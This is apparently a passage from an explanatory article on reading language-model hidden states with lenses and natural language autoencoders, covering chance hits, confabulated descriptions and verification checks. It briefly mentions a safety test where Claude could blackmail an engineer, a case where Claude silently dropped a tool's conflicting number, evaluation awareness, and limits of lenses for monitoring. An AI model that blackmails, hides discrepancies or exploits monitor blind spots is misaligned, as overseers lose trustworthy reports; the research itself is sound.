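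This is a strong test of whether the label "10 × 3" is right, because the number has to change in a specific way. It doesn't show that the model uses the 30 afterwards. Showing that would require replacing the vector itself. The researchers also warn that Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors project onto sensible numbers. Models that learn to reason in vectors without such examples could be much harder to read.

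### How many relevant words luck would produce

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a reader would accept 200 of them as relevant to a prompt. For a prompt about a company's accounts, these might include "audit", "fraud", "tax", "hide" and "money". A grid with 30 layers, 20 positions and ten tokens per cell has 6,000 entries. If every entry were a random token, the expected number of relevant ones would be

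$$30 \times 20 \times 10 \times \frac{200}{50{,}000} = 24.$$

Two dozen suggestive words are more than enough for a story about a model that intends to hide fraud, and here they come from a process that contains no information at all. The number falls quickly if the reader names one word before looking:

| What counts as a hit | Entries searched | Expected hits from random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 200 relevant words, anywhere in the grid | 6,000 | 24 |
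| One word named in advance, anywhere in the grid | 6,000 | 0.12 |
| One word named in advance, at one position | 300 | 0.006 |

Real readouts are more misleading than random tokens because hidden states in neighbouring layers are similar, so an accidental word tends to appear in several cells in a row. The expected number of hits is still 24, but they form clusters that look like a sustained thought. Ten neighbouring cells with the same word are therefore closer to one observation than to ten.

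The topic of the prompt also raises the scores of related words, as "shark" did for "submarine". In layers where a lens works well, far more than 24 entries may be relevant without any of them being a step. A better baseline is therefore to apply the same lens to a prompt on the same topic that doesn't require the supposed step. If "fraud" appears just as often when the model only has to copy out the accounts, its appearance isn't evidence that the model reasoned about fraud.

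### Readouts that nobody can interpret

At some positions and layers, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the Jacobian lens's top tokens. They suggest that these tokens may reflect noise from averaging the Jacobians, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise. They can't tell which explanation applies and haven't measured how often this happens.

Noise is the simplest explanation, and the errors of direct projections described earlier produce a lot of it. One way to test for noise is to refit the lens on different text. The projected tokens should mostly stay the same if they reflect the hidden state, but change if they came from chance features of the original text.

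Concepts whose names take more than one token appear as fragments, as "black hole" did. In models that split numbers into digits, even "21" has no vocabulary entry. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for such concepts. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of passages that the word would naturally continue, then adjusted the average to separate that word from the others. The template lens recovered "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens gave only "phot". But it sometimes showed the answer instead of an intermediate step, as the tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words kept appearing at the top of its results.

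The third explanation, that the tokens carry content the reader fails to recognise, is the hardest to rule out. While testing the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, the outside reviewer and two colleagues noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in readouts for English text. Anyone who didn't read Chinese might have dismissed them as junk. The tokens tended to appear after ambiguous text, such as crossword clues, puns and lines that might or might not be poetry, and were much rarer in encyclopedia articles.

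When the team steered the model away from these tokens, it less often identified the kind of text it was given. After "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally explained the pun, but under steering it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The result is preliminary. The team chose the prompts because the tokens were prominent there, steering at a single position didn't work, and the tokens also appeared after gibberish, so they may only mark confusion. Even so, a foreign word in a readout could be a sign of real processing. Its strangeness alone is a poor reason either to discard it or to think it has a secret meaning.

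### A list does not say who did what

Even a readout of correct words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", doesn't show how the words are related. Those relationships matter most when someone uses readouts to look for dangerous reasoning. In one safety test, Claude played an email assistant that could blackmail an engineer, and the readouts included "leverage". That word would fit a model that was considering blackmail or one that had rejected it.

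*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether a lens reveals which concept fills which role. It found that the lens shows the model's reports about roles, rather than how the model ties the concepts together internally. It concludes that this limits such lenses' use in monitoring when the harmless and harmful versions of a situation involve the same concepts. More accurate word rankings wouldn't help, because the two versions could produce the same ranking.

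### Whole sentences, some of them invented

Full sentences can express the relations that a list leaves out. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn a hidden state into a short written description. They use two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error:

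$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. But the formula doesn't measure whether a description is true. A description scores well if it leads the reconstructor to the right vector, and a false statement on the right subject can help with that. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

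When the researchers tried the method on the carrot couplet, the description for Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after "grab it" mentioned "rabbit" and "habit" as likely rhymes. In the description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two outputs. The model replaced the rabbit ending about half the time, mostly with "mouse" or "house", so the description contained some accurate information about the coming rhyme. But descriptions from the same example also quoted supposedly earlier lines, such as "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that were not in the prompt.

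Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes. Claims about the general subject were true more often than specific details, and so were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the original. Nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking this way, and they may be false at a different rate.

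Reconstruction is also a poor way to check individual claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had a model choose between the true account of a hidden state and a rival. When the rival described a different hidden state, the model chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was a fluent version of the same account with one, two or four false claims, the model chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So even if a description is detailed enough to identify its hidden state, that gives little assurance that every sentence in it is true.

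Studies disagree about whether training increases the rate of false claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial but roughly constant rate in Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a rate that grows during training in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, and propose a different training objective that slows the growth. The studies used different models and counted false claims differently, so their results may not conflict. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by extending the method, in some cases to draw on several layers and positions. They also found that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

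Readers of a word list have to connect the words themselves and may do so wrongly, whereas a written description already states the connections, which makes an invented one harder to notice.

### Checks, from weakest to strongest

The least demanding check is a comparison with random or shuffled data, as in the search for solutions to the wrong maths problems. A simple version that works for any readout is to mix it with readouts from unrelated prompts and ask someone who hasn't seen the prompts to match each readout to its prompt. If that person can't do better than guessing, the apparent message came from knowing the answer. Passing this test rules out luck, but the readout may still reflect only the topic.

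Naming the target words before looking is stricter, because researchers can't then choose among 200 relevant words afterwards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this when it tested whether the Jacobian lens could predict a model's behaviour. It took its target words from Gurnee and colleagues, added a control list, and used their published range of layers, so the behaviour being predicted couldn't influence the choice of layers. It still read each list at 11 points in the text, so a good result at one point should be discounted somewhat, because there were ten other chances to find one. Fixed targets also can't reveal anything unexpected. Researchers who want to explore can look freely at one set of prompts, write down what they think they have found, and test it on a new set.

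Agreement between lenses helps exclude errors specific to one method, but the logit lens and the Jacobian lens are only partly independent. Both end with the same unembedding, and they give similar results in the upper layers. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the Jacobian lens ranked the next token far worse than the logit lens did on GPT-2, so a word that only one lens shows isn't necessarily false. A method that doesn't project onto the vocabulary gives better support than a second lens.

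In one such case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The written descriptions of its hidden states referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the number, and earlier descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 itself. An attribution graph also showed the answer coming mainly from that earlier calculation.

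Intervention is the strongest check when it should produce a particular new answer. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from giving 8 as the number of legs, but swapping "spider" for "ant" in the hidden states should make it answer 6. The test is best when the new answer doesn't contain the swapped word and comes immediately. The outside reviewer is less convinced by experiments that remove words such as "fake" from the hidden states and then let the model write at length. The intervention may only stop the model from writing "fake", and the changed text would then influence everything that follows. In the leg example, the model answers without first writing "ant", so the swap has to work through the hidden states.
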